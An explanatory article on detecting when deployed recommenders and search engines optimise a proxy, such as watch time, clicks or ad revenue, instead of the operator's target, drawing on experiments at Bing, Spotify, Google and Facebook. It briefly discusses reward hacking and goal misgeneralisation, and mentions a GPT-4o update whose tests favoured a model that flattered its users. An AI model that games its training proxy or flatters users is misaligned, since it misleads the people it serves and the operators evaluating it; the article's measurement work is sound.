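# Detecting when a deployed machine-learning system optimises the wrong target

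## What a proxy is and how a deployed system is checked against its target

Commercial machine-learning systems mostly make choices, such as which video to play next or which patients to call in for extra care. Developers train and tune these systems on numbers that are easy to record (clicks, costs, thumbs-up ratings), because the outcome the operator wants is usually slow or expensive to measure. A system can then raise the number while the outcome stays the same or gets worse. To detect this, operators and outside auditors track several measurements at once and compare the system's choices with those a different system would have made for the same people.

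A target is what the operator wants a system to achieve. YouTube's help pages, for example, list long-term viewer satisfaction among the goals of its recommendation system. Server logs do not record satisfaction, so engineers train the ranking model on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. For video, a common proxy is watch time. The trained system's policy is the rule by which it chooses a video in each situation. A policy that recommends long videos which people leave running in the background raises watch time without making viewers more satisfied. Raising the proxy in ways that leave the target unchanged or make it worse is called proxy-goal optimisation. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error against a score, researchers call it reward hacking and have proposed formal definitions of it.

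Operators do change their proxies. According to YouTube's own account of its recommender, the company learned in 2011 that people often click on a video without really watching it, and in 2012 it added watch time as a signal. Views immediately fell by 20%, which the company accepted. Watch time was also flawed, because people stay up late watching things they later regret. YouTube now also asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". A model predicts ratings for viewers who did not respond, and engineers hold back some real ratings to check the predictions.

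Such answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of viewers click on it, or less than one answer per ten thousand views. It appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so a viewer who dislikes a long video and leaves after three seconds never sees it. Signals that are easier to collect are a poor replacement, though. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) reports that when Meta compared its older rules for guessing viewers' interests with survey answers, viewers confirmed 48.3% of the videos the rules had marked as a match. Surveys also measure the target imperfectly, but they are a better measure than most logs contain.

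### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the number that people try to raise, which for a machine-learning system is the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which the link between goal and measure breaks.

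The regressional variant comes from error in the proxy. Let G be the target and M the proxy, with M = G + ε, where ε is random noise. Selecting videos with a high M selects for both high G and high ε. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a video two units above average on M is, on average, only one unit above average on G. Watch time contains plenty of this error. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on short-video feeds, notes that watch time depends on a video's length and does not always reflect interest. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no inexact proxy avoids this variant. In their simple model, however, the target still rises, but by less than the proxy does.

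Extremal failures occur when optimisation pushes a system into conditions unlike any in which people checked the proxy. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives the example of a search engine. Market share can be a sensible long-term goal, but worse results raise the engine's share of queries for a while because people have to type more queries to find an answer.

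The causal variant arises when someone acts on a correlation and the action breaks it. Kohavi and Longbotham describe how subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more crashes cancel less often, because heavy users encounter more crashes and are also less likely to cancel. A system that learned to cause crashes in order to keep subscribers would produce more crashes without the lower cancellation rate that had accompanied them.

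In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own goals. When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, a title and thumbnail promising Wimbledon highlights could draw viewers to a video of someone talking about the match in a bedroom. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the four variants often occur together, and in a real product it can be hard to tell which one is occurring.

A proxy can still be useful, but optimising it can help at first and do harm later. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper that builds on earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, shows this with a small model. The value of a situation is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Maximising x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a value of about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who starts at x = 3, y = 3,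 where the value is 6. Someone who starts at x = 2, y = 2, with a value of 4, ends up slightly better off, but could have reached a value of 6 by stopping on the way at x = 4, y = 2.

Neth defines actual proxy loss as the value of the starting point minus the value of the point where proxy optimisation ends. Ideal proxy loss replaces the starting point with the best attainable situation, which here has a value of about 6.64. For the person who began at (2, 2), the actual loss is slightly negative and the ideal loss is about 2.4. Comparing a system with its previous version gives evidence about the actual loss. It can show that a new recommender is better than the old one, but not how much better than both a recommender could be. The model describes only where optimisation ends, not when a proxy goes bad, so operators have to keep measuring.

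### Comparing a policy with its baseline

Write V_k(π) for the average of metric k when policy π is running. The baseline policy π0 is whatever the system under test has to beat, perhaps last month's version or a simple rule such as showing the newest videos first. The change against the baseline is then

Δ_k = V_k(π) − V_k(π0).

With K metrics there are K such changes, and multi-objective monitoring means checking all of them, (Δ_1, …, Δ_K), instead of only the one that the system was trained to raise. Kohavi and Longbotham report a case from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where a team added extra links to advertisements. Revenue per user rose, but user engagement and page loading got worse, which the team could not have seen from revenue alone. The team then cut the average number of advertisements per query, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no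 net effect on users.

Checking many metrics at once produces false positives. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft compute over 1,000 metrics for each experiment. Even if a change had no effect, about 50 of 1,000 metrics would cross the usual 5% threshold of significance by chance. The companies therefore base decisions on one or a few key metrics. They use the rest for diagnosis, and look into one when its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect) falls below about 0.001. They also call in data scientists when two metrics that normally move together go in opposite directions. This is useful for detecting proxy-goal optimisation, because a proxy is chosen on the basis that it normally moves with a measure of its target.

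The running system's records give V_k(π) directly. V_k(π0) has to be estimated, because nobody can observe the same viewers in the same week under the old policy. This is called counterfactual evaluation, and it can use experiments, logs from another policy (off-policy evaluation) or simulation.

The standard experiment is the A/B test. A program randomly assigns each user to the baseline or the new policy and keeps them there on every visit. Both groups run at the same time, and analysts report the difference between their averages with a confidence interval. Because assignment is random, with enough users the groups differ systematically only in the policy. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend at least thousands of users and at least a full week, and they list checks on the experiment system. In an A/A test, both groups get the same version, so a test at the 95% confidence level should report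 a significant difference about 5% of the time. If a planned even split comes out clearly uneven, the assignment or the logging is probably faulty.

A dashboard shows only V_k(π) over time, which can change for reasons other than the policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that viewers averaged 50 minutes a day in November, and that the service launches a new policy on 1 December. By the end of the month the average is 54 minutes. If the service had kept a random half of its viewers on the old policy and they reached 53.5 minutes, the holidays or something else common to both groups produced 3.5 of the four extra minutes, and the policy produced half a minute. A changing user base can even reverse the sign of the change. If a million newcomers who watch 20 minutes each join a million viewers who watch 60, the average drops to 40 although nobody is watching less. In an A/B test the newcomers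 fall into both groups in equal proportion, so they cancel out of Δ_k. This works only while the split stays fixed. If an operator moves more users to the new policy just as the holidays begin, holiday viewing makes up more of the new policy's average than of the old one's.

Even with random assignment, a test relies on the assumption that one user's version does not affect another user's results. This may well be false on a video service, because uploaders who respond to the new policy change the stock of videos for both groups. A two-week test can also miss slow effects. Kohavi and colleagues describe holdouts as the usual supplement. The operator launches the new version based on early indicators but keeps a random group on the old one to check whether long-term metrics are consistent with those indicators.

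### Reading the pattern of signs

Suppose the video service runs such a test for two weeks and looks at two entries of the vector, watch time and the share of surveyed viewers who say they are satisfied. The figures below are invented.

| Watch time | Satisfied viewers | What the pattern supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | +1 point | The new policy serves the target better than the baseline does | Engineers trained the policy on the same survey; unhappy viewers left and stopped answering |
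| +3% | no change | The extra watching brings no extra satisfaction | Too few answers to detect a change; satisfaction responds slowly |
| +3% | −1 point | Proxy-goal optimisation | A different mix of people answered; viewers dislike any change at first; a logging fault |
| +3%, with likes and shares also up | not measured | People use the service more | Satisfaction may have risen, fallen or stayed the same |

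Meta's test fits the pattern in the first row. Among its more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. But Meta had trained the new component to predict answers to its interest survey, so the survey is part of the proxy and Goodhart's law applies to it too. Meta also reports better user retention, which is more independent evidence because it isn't measured by a survey, though people can keep returning to a service they do not much like.

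A survey can find no difference in satisfaction between two groups even when there is one. If 70% of viewers are satisfied and 2,000 in each group answer, the 95% interval around the difference is about ±2.8 points, so a real loss of one or two points could go undetected. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points takes about 65,000 answers per group, which at Kuaishou's response rate requires some 650 million views in each.

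Of the four combinations, a rising proxy with a falling target measure is the strongest evidence. Random noise in the proxy cannot produce it in the simple regressional model, because there the target rises too. If the fall is real, an investigator should look for one of the other three mechanisms. Repeating the test guards against chance and logging faults, and running it for longer shows whether the fall was only a temporary dislike of something new.

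In the last row every available number is good, which probably makes this pattern the easiest to mistake for success. Adding more metrics of activity does not help if none of them measures the target. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, compares the deployed recommender with alternative algorithms on engagement. It rightly avoids precise claims about consumer welfare, because the same viewing choices can have different implications for welfare depending on the reasons behind them.

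### A poor objective and a different learned aim

A fall in satisfaction can come from two different faults. In the first, the operator gave the system a poor objective, such as raising watch time, and the policy learned to pursue it. In the second, the objective was sound but the system learned a different aim from it. For example, suppose the operator trained the policy on satisfaction ratings, and nearly all the highly rated videos in the training data came from channels the viewer already knew. A policy that favours familiar channels would have scored about as well in training as one that favours satisfying videos. The difference appears only later, for instance when viewers tire of their old channels and the policy keeps recommending those channels. AI safety researchers often call the first fault a failure of outer alignment, and the second a failure of inner alignment or goal misgeneralisation.

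A poor objective needs replacing, while a different learned aim needs training data that includes familiar videos that don't satisfy and unfamiliar ones that do. Outcome metrics give at most a hint as to which fault is present, because the vector of Δ_k records the effects of running one policy instead of another, and many different aims, or none, could have produced the same effects. If the objective is poor, the trained quantity should keep rising while the target falls. If the system has learned a different aim, the trained quantity may itself fall once conditions change, but an out-of-date model or an ordinary software bug would produce the same pattern. For stronger evidence, engineers have to read the objective itself or set up cases in which the two candidate rules lead to different choices, such as a choice between a good video from an unknown channel and a dull one from a favourite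 channel.

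## Bing's ranking bug: why one metric is not enough

A bug in an experiment at Microsoft's Bing gave one group of users very poor search results. Bing's executives had set long-term goals that included a larger share of search queries and more revenue per search. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user in that group rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

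Queries rose because people had to search again. The ads also became more useful relative to the bad results next to them, so people clicked more ads. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

Nobody had trained a system to give bad results, but tuning Bing's ranking on either metric in short tests would have pushed it in the same direction as the bug. Kohavi and colleagues point out that to pursue these metrics, Bing would have had to make its results worse on purpose. The case is good evidence that two sensible metrics can mislead together, but it does not show that a third metric revealed the bug, because they do not say how the team found it.

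### Which part of the query count should rise

Bing's query share is its number of distinct queries in a month divided by the number on all search engines. (If a user repeats a query within half an hour, the two count as one.) Bing can count its own queries directly, and the 2012 paper splits that count into three terms:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

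A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should usually fall, because people want to finish a task quickly. But they also fall when people give up, so the paper recommends reducing them only if users complete their tasks. Ideally Bing would count queries per task, but tasks are hard to identify in a log.

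An experiment cannot measure how a change affects the number of users per month, because an even split gives each version about the same number of users however good it is. The idea that better search will bring in more users is therefore an assumption.

Total queries can rise even when people visit less often. As an invented example, suppose that users of the normal version average 5 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 10 queries in total. With the bug, they average 4.9 sessions with 2.25 queries in each, or about 11 in total. Queries rise by about 10%, although sessions fall by 2%. The paper gives no figure for sessions per user in the buggy experiment. It describes a bug in another experiment that gave users a very bad experience, after which the affected groups had not fully recovered even three months later.

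### The overall evaluation criterion

Experimenters judge a change by a quantity called the overall evaluation criterion (OEC). Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on experiments, say that an OEC must be measurable in an experiment lasting a week or two, and that there must be reason to believe that raising it causes progress towards the long-term goal. Revenue meets the first requirement but not the second, because a search engine can raise revenue for a while by covering its pages with advertisements. Bing's OEC therefore weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user.

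Whether a combined score would expose the bug depends on its weights. Suppose Bing scored each experiment as the percentage change in revenue plus w times the percentage change in sessions per user. With a 30% gain in revenue and the invented 2% loss of sessions, the bug would count as an improvement if w were below 15. A weight larger than that is reasonable if sessions per user hardly ever moves. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, say that few experiments at Bing improve it significantly. For illustration, they assume that the effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%, which would put a 2% change eight standard deviations from the mean.

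A successful experiment at Bing shows why revenue should be checked alongside other metrics. In 2012 a developer tested longer headlines for advertisements, and within hours an alert warned that revenue was implausibly high. The 12% gain was real and worth over $100 million a year in the United States. The team repeated the experiment several times without finding significant harm to the main measures of user experience. The ranking bug raised revenue per user by more than twice as much, so it would look like the better change on that metric alone.

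Sessions per user is still a proxy. Someone who retries a failed search an hour later adds a session, and people without easy access to another search engine may keep coming back to a bad one. Sessions per user is a better proxy than the number of queries because bad results should eventually lower it, whereas they raise the query count immediately.

Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend a single overall evaluation criterion (OEC), possibly a weighted combination of metrics, so that a whole organisation can agree on what it is trying to improve. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), three statisticians at Spotify, argue that a good OEC takes long research to develop, that one number may not suit a company with several kinds of business, and that experimenters struggle to interpret a complicated formula. An OEC also usually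 leaves out checks on whether the experiment worked. Spotify keeps the metrics separate and uses a fixed rule to combine the results.

### How Spotify turns a scorecard into a decision

Spotify's rule uses four kinds of metric, which the company also explains in a blog post of the same title. In the table, δ is the true difference between the new version and the old one, and m is a margin the team chooses in advance. Each metric is arranged so that higher is better.

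| Kind of metric | Example | Condition for launching the change |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | Significant evidence that δ > 0 on at least one |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Significant evidence that δ > −m on every one |
| Deterioration | Share of users without a crash | No significant evidence that δ < 0 on any; success and guardrail metrics must pass this too |
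| Quality | Numbers of users in each group | No significant evidence that the experiment went wrong |

A success metric gets a superiority test, which looks for evidence of improvement. A guardrail metric, which a change need not improve but must not harm by more than a set margin, gets a non-inferiority test. If the margin for sales is 1%, for example, the team launches the change only if it has evidence that sales have not fallen by more than 1%. A deterioration metric gets an inferiority test, which looks for evidence of harm, and the change passes if there is none. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* (updated 2026), says teams new to experiments often start with inferiority tests for their guardrails, because these need no margin, and almost all move to non-inferiority tests within a year. He thinks much of the benefit comes from having to decide how much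 loss on one metric is acceptable for a gain on another.

The rule determines how to correct for testing many metrics at once. Let α be the acceptable probability of launching a change that should fail, often 5%. With five independent success metrics, each tested at 5%, a change that does nothing has a 23% chance of appearing to improve at least one. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore test each of the S success metrics at α/S, which is 1% here.

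Guardrails do not need this correction, because adding more of them cannot make a harmful launch more likely. A change that truly harms podcast listening by the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing the podcast guardrail, and it must also pass all the others.

Requiring a change to pass every guardrail makes a good change less likely to launch. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. If each guardrail test has 80% power and the metrics are independent, a harmless change passes all of five guardrails only 33% of the time, and all of ten only 11% of the time. To keep the probability of rejecting a good change to at most β, Schultzberg and colleagues allow each success and guardrail test a failure probability of only β/(G + 1), where G is the number of guardrails. With four guardrails and β = 20%, this is 4%, so each test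 needs 96% power. The deterioration and quality tests can also stop a good change, but according to Spotify, their effect on the required power is negligible at the false-alarm rates it commonly uses, such as 1%.

Even with these corrections, α is only the error rate for changes that should fail. The share of apparent improvements that are false also depends on how many ideas work in the first place. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, write π for the share of ideas that do not work and give the false positive risk as

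(α/2)π / [(α/2)π + (1 − β)(1 − π)].

Kohavi and colleagues halve α when calculating the share of significant improvements that are false, because only the improvements among the results of a two-sided test count as successes. With α = 5% and 80% power, about 6% of significant improvements are false if one idea in three works, and 22% if one in ten does. The share is much higher when power is low. Kohavi and colleagues criticise a published test in which 12 of 75 visitors to a new web page signed up or bought something, against 3 of 82 on the old page, a rise of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. They estimate the test's power at about 3%, so the result is more likely false than true even if a third of such ideas work.

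Repeating an experiment is the best protection against a chance result. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a catalogue of twelve ways Microsoft's teams misread metrics, describes a Bing test that improved one of the main metrics in the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), with a p-value of 0.029. Bing reran the test with twice as many users and found no significant change.

### When a quiet guardrail means a weak test

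Like a satisfaction survey with too few answers, a guardrail test with too few users can miss real harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that users average 5 sessions during an experiment, with a standard deviation of 7.5. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²

users, where σ is the standard deviation and Δ the difference that the team wants to detect. With 100,000 users in each group, Δ comes to about 0.094 sessions, or 1.9%. Detecting a change of 0.25% takes about 5.65 million users in each group, because a difference one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many users. If effects are spread out as the 2014 paper assumes, about two thirds of all changes move sessions per user by less than 0.25%.

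Running the experiment for longer may not narrow the confidence interval for sessions per user. More users join, which narrows the interval for most metrics, but the gap between heavy and light users also widens. For sessions per user, the two effects nearly cancel out. In Bing's data, Kohavi and colleagues found that the interval's width, as a percentage of the average, changed by less than 10% over 31 days. They advise putting more users into the experiment each day.

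The choice between the two kinds of guardrail test matters most when there is little data. Suppose a change lowers sessions per user by 1%, and the experiment has the same 100,000 users per group. A one-sided inferiority test at the 5% level finds no significant harm in 56% of such experiments, so the change passes. With a non-inferiority test and a margin of 1%, it passes in only 5%. However, a harmless change passes this stricter test only 44% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 280,000 users per group. Spotify's correction requires 96% with four guardrails, which takes about 520,000 per group.

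Experimenters sometimes treat a result that is not statistically significant as evidence of no effect. In one test on Microsoft's MSN.com, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. Dmitriev and colleagues warn against reading this as no effect. The test had 80% power only for changes of 7.8% or more, but the site's managers would regard a change of 0.5% as meaningful.

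According to *Beyond Winning* (2025), Spotify counts a neutral experiment as informative only if the test had enough users for every metric. About 64% of its experiments produce a result that the company considers good enough to base a decision on. In the two divisions that run about four fifths of its experiments, only about 12% find an improvement to launch. Schultzberg adds that guardrails trigger rollbacks in 42% of Spotify's experiments. That figure suggests that guardrails catch many harmful changes, but it comes from a post promoting the company's experimentation software, which doesn't break it down, so it is hard to say how many of the rollbacks prevented real harm.

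### Reading clicks correctly

Large samples do not help if analysts misunderstand what a metric measures. Several of Microsoft's examples involve clicks, which are easy to count and increase. Xbox tried new images and messages for products on sale, and many more people clicked through to the sale. In some of these tests revenue did not rise, although the tests had enough statistical power to detect an increase, so the extra clicks had mostly wasted people's time.

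In another case, MSN.com replaced a button that opened the Outlook.com website with one that opened a mail program on the user's computer. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it by 27%. Retention and satisfaction metrics did not change significantly, so a check for harm alone would have passed the new button. The size of the gain made the analysts suspicious, and they found that clicks on the button were falling quickly from day to day. They concluded that people who wanted the website kept clicking in confusion, and perhaps tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment early.

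Clicks can also rise because a site records them better. When a user moves to another page, browsers often drop the message that reports the click, and Safari sometimes lost over 50% of these messages. When Bing added code that slightly slowed the page after a click, more messages got through, so users appeared to click more on a slower page. Kohavi and colleagues recommend comparing browsers, because Internet Explorer did not drop the messages. A rise that appears only in the other browsers is probably due to better logging.

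A proxy can also fall when the product improves. When MSN.com moved a group of links higher up its front page, the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. Clicks on the links rose by 74%, but the number of times users saw them rose by 200%. Revenue also rose, and Microsoft judged the change a success. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend that a scorecard show the numerator and denominator of every ratio as separate metrics.

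Averages over all pages can hide a guardrail failure. Bing tested a new way of choosing advertisements that was meant to raise revenue without showing more of them. Revenue rose by 2.3% and advertisements per page fell by 0.6%, but the fall came entirely from pages that people reloaded by pressing the back button. On the pages people saw first after a query, the number of advertisements rose by 0.3%, so Bing decided the change had missed its goal.

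Microsoft also uses automatic alarms. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a system that shut down experiments when they seriously harmed key metrics. The ranking bug raised both queries and revenue, so neither metric would have triggered a shutdown. By 2017 Microsoft's system also shut down experiments after unexpectedly large gains. Such an alarm could have caught the bug, but people still have to investigate, since the longer headlines also set off an alert.

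### Harm that no metric covers

Spotify's rule protects only what someone has chosen to measure. Suppose a search engine starts showing answers that are clear and convincing but more often wrong. People finish their task after one query, leave satisfied and come back the next day, so queries per session fall and sessions per user rise, both of which count as improvements. Revenue holds up. The new version does well on every metric, and a larger experiment would only make that result more certain. The harm shows up only if someone checks whether the answers are true. OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 GPT-4o update had a similar gap, and the results favoured a model that flattered its users.

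Using several different proxies helps with part of the problem. In *When Proxy Metrics Break* (updated 2026), Schultzberg uses the example of how many songs Spotify users like, which can indicate that they will keep using the service. If a team makes the like button larger, likes go up, but people enjoy the music no more than before. He has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% while the long-term metric barely moved. He advises combining proxies that differ from one another, because a change aimed at one is unlikely to raise them all, and keeping a 10% holdout for several weeks after a launch. Neither step would reveal the wrong answers in the search example, since none of the usual proxies depends on whether an answer is true.

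Complaints can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure, but they also need interpretation. When MSN made its link to the Hotmail email service open in a new tab for all users in the United States, 20% of the feedback messages on the first day were about the change, and most of those were negative. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the share fell to 4% in the second week and 2% in the third and fourth, while the improvements in key metrics lasted. Most people had probably got used to the new tab, but some may simply have stopped writing in.

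## Google's search ads: effects that appear after the test has ended

Google earns money when people click the ads on its search pages, so showing more ads raises revenue immediately. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, and most of that learning can happen after a two-week test has ended. Google's engineers call this ads blindness. The opposite is ads sightedness, where people find the ads useful and start clicking on them more often. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured both.

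In a short test, revenue is a proxy for what Google will earn once users have adjusted. Revenue is the right quantity to measure, but a short test measures it too soon. The problem with Bing's query count was different, because it went up when the results were bad.

Running the test for longer is not enough, because after three months the difference in revenue between the two groups combines the direct effect of the extra ads with the effect of what users have learned. As an invented example, suppose extra ads raise revenue by 6% in November but only 4% in January, because advertisers bid less after Christmas. The drop looks like ads blindness even if no user has changed. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, a blog post about the work, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang say they found it "basically impossible" to correct for such changes with a statistical model. Too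 many things can alter the direct effect, and the result would have depended so heavily on the model's assumptions that it might not have been credible enough for important business decisions.

### The post-period

The engineers changed the design of the experiment instead. They used A/A tests, which Google normally runs to find faults in its experiment system. The design has three stages:

1. In the pre-period, both groups see the normal ads, and the engineers check that they behave alike.
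2. In the treatment period, which can last several months, one group sees more ads and the other sees the normal number. Nobody changes groups.
3. In the post-period, both groups see the same ads again.

Nobody sees the extra ads in the post-period, so they no longer have a direct effect. Apart from chance, any remaining difference in how often the two groups click must come from what they saw before. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this method gave reliable and repeatable measurements for a wide variety of changes. Its main drawback is that the engineers learn nothing about users' habits until the treatment period ends.

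### The cookie-day comparison

The engineers added a second experiment to follow the learning while it happens. Google's experiments usually group users by cookie, the small file a website uses to recognise a browser. In the main experiment, each cookie stays in its group for months. In the second, a program picks new cookies from a large pool every day and shows those users the extra ads for that day only. They see the normal ads on nearly all other days, so they have the habits of normal users.

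On any given day, the long-exposed users and the newly picked users see the same ads, and seasonal changes and system updates affect both groups alike. If the long-exposed users click less, it is because of their longer exposure.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranked them. Users clicked more or less over time depending on the average quality of the ads they saw, and in each case their behaviour approached a new stable level. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Such a curve has the form

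L(t) = L∞(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where L(t) is the learned change in clicking after t days, L∞ is the change once learning is complete, and τ is the time constant, the number of days after which about 63% of the learning has happened.

### A gain that becomes a loss

Suppose Google shows more ads and revenue immediately rises by 6%. Users then learn to click less, by up to 8%, with a time constant of 60 days. If revenue is proportional to clicks, the total change after t days is

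1.06 × [1 − 0.08(1 − e^(−t/60))] − 1.

All these figures are invented.

| Day | Newly picked users against normal users | Long-exposed against newly picked users | Long-exposed against normal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6% | 0% | +6% |
| 14 | +6% | −1.7% | +4.2% |
| 30 | +6% | −3.1% | +2.7% |
| 74 | +6% | −5.7% | 0% |
| 90 | +6% | −6.2% | −0.6% |
| Eventually | +6% | −8% | −2.5% |

A two-week A/B test measures the average effect over its 14 days, about +5.1%. The effect turns negative near day 74, but revenue over the first 90 days is still up 1.9%, and the losses do not cancel the earlier gains until about day 198. A manager who compares quarterly revenue would probably count the change as a success.

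If the post-period begins on day 90, the long-exposed group initially clicks 6.2% less. People can also unlearn the habit, and if they do so as fast as they learned it, the average difference is 5.9% over a one-week post-period but only 4.9% over 30 days. A longer post-period therefore makes the estimate more precise, but the effect it measures is smaller.

A known learning rate lets engineers predict the final effect early. By day 30, 39% of the learning has happened, so a measured fall of 3.1% in clicks implies a final fall of 8%. This prediction assumes that users learn from this change as quickly as they did from earlier ones. If the time constant is really 90 days, the same measurement implies a final fall of 11% in clicks and almost 6% in revenue.

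### What Google did with the measurements

Each study usually took about three months, so Google had very few from which to build a predictive model. A model built from so few studies can easily overfit, which means it fits chance patterns in the data. Analysts usually check for this with cross-validation, fitting the model to some of the studies and testing it on the rest. But several of Google's studies tested similar changes, and if similar studies end up in both groups, the model looks more accurate than it is. Hohnhold and colleagues recommend keeping similar studies in the same group and choosing simple models that people can interpret.

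Google's models predicted how users would react from the quality of the ads, including their relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. The models worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. Google used the results to build an overall evaluation criterion that takes long-term effects into account. In 2011 it also changed the rule that decides which ads appear, to give more weight to whether users are satisfied after clicking.

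On smartphones the learned effects were strong, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say that both users and the business benefited. A short A/B test might well have led Google to reject the cut because of the revenue lost at the start.

One objection is that people delete cookies, so cookies that last three months may belong to unusual users. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicts whether users will click more or less, and they see no obvious reason for it to predict a fault in the cookies. They also ran checks with changes that should have no effect, and found that larger changes had larger effects. This is good evidence that users learn, but the size of the effect could still differ for people who often delete their cookies. The experiments don't measure how advertisers react, because both groups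 of users see ads from the same advertisers.

### How often effects reverse

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 people from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that an effect rarely changes sign between a short and a long test, so Google's case could be an exception. They also thought that publications exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Changes in size are more common. At Pinterest, for example, the effect of notification badges on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% but remained positive.

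The participants named three kinds of change where reversals are more likely. These are changes to how a system judges the quality of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of games, and some pricing experiments. The examples for content quality closely resemble proxy-goal optimisation:

- Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality rules. After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. The rules against clickbait and pages filled with ads had made the most difference.
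- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group.
- Facebook stopped sending some users notifications that were not relevant to them. They spent less time on the service at first, but more than the control group after a year.

An engineer who tuned these systems using two- or three-week tests would have removed the quality rules and kept the irrelevant notifications. Even if reversals are rare among all experiments, they may be common among the changes that an optimiser of short-term activity would choose.

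It is also hard to know how rare these effects are. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, since few platforms run many long experiments. Teams usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, especially when they are obviously bad. The remaining long experiments therefore provide little evidence about the long-term effects of the changes that teams stopped testing.

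### Facebook without ads

The longest experiment of this kind found little of the harm people might have expected. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a randomly chosen group of about 0.5% of its users. It assigns people to the group when they open an account, so they have hardly ever seen an ad on the service. Facebook created this holdout to check that its systems were working, but researchers can also use it to study how years of advertising affect users.

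In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, including 13,449 from the group without ads. They offered each person a single amount of money to give up Facebook for a month, between $5 and $100 in the United States. They honoured a random 2% of the choices, so people had a reason to answer honestly. They then estimated the price at which half the users would accept.

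That price was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −$3.06 to +$1.25, so ads may have reduced Facebook's value to a typical user by almost 10%, or slightly increased it. But people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, a statistically significant difference. If Meta had used time spent as its proxy for value to users, it would have concluded that ads do considerable harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may lead people away from the site, and conclude that time spent is probably a poor measure here.

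These results are consistent with Google's, because people can learn to ignore ads and still value the service as much as before. The experiment compares the normal number of ads with almost none, so it cannot show what would happen if Facebook doubled them. The survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it missed anyone who had left because of the ads. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta during the study.

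Other experiments with ads have had mixed results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one on a search engine in which users who saw more ads were more satisfied than those who saw fewer. At Pandora, a music service, more audio ads reduced listening over 21 months, by three times as much as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

### Predicting the outcome with a surrogate

Few companies can wait months for every decision. A surrogate is a metric that they can measure within days and use to predict a change's effect on a slow outcome. Let T be the version a user gets, S the surrogate and Y the long-term outcome. The surrogacy condition is

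Y ⊥ T | S,

which means that once S is known, T carries no further information about Y. Two groups of users with the same value of S must do equally well in the long run, whichever version they had. The whole effect of the change must therefore pass through the surrogate.

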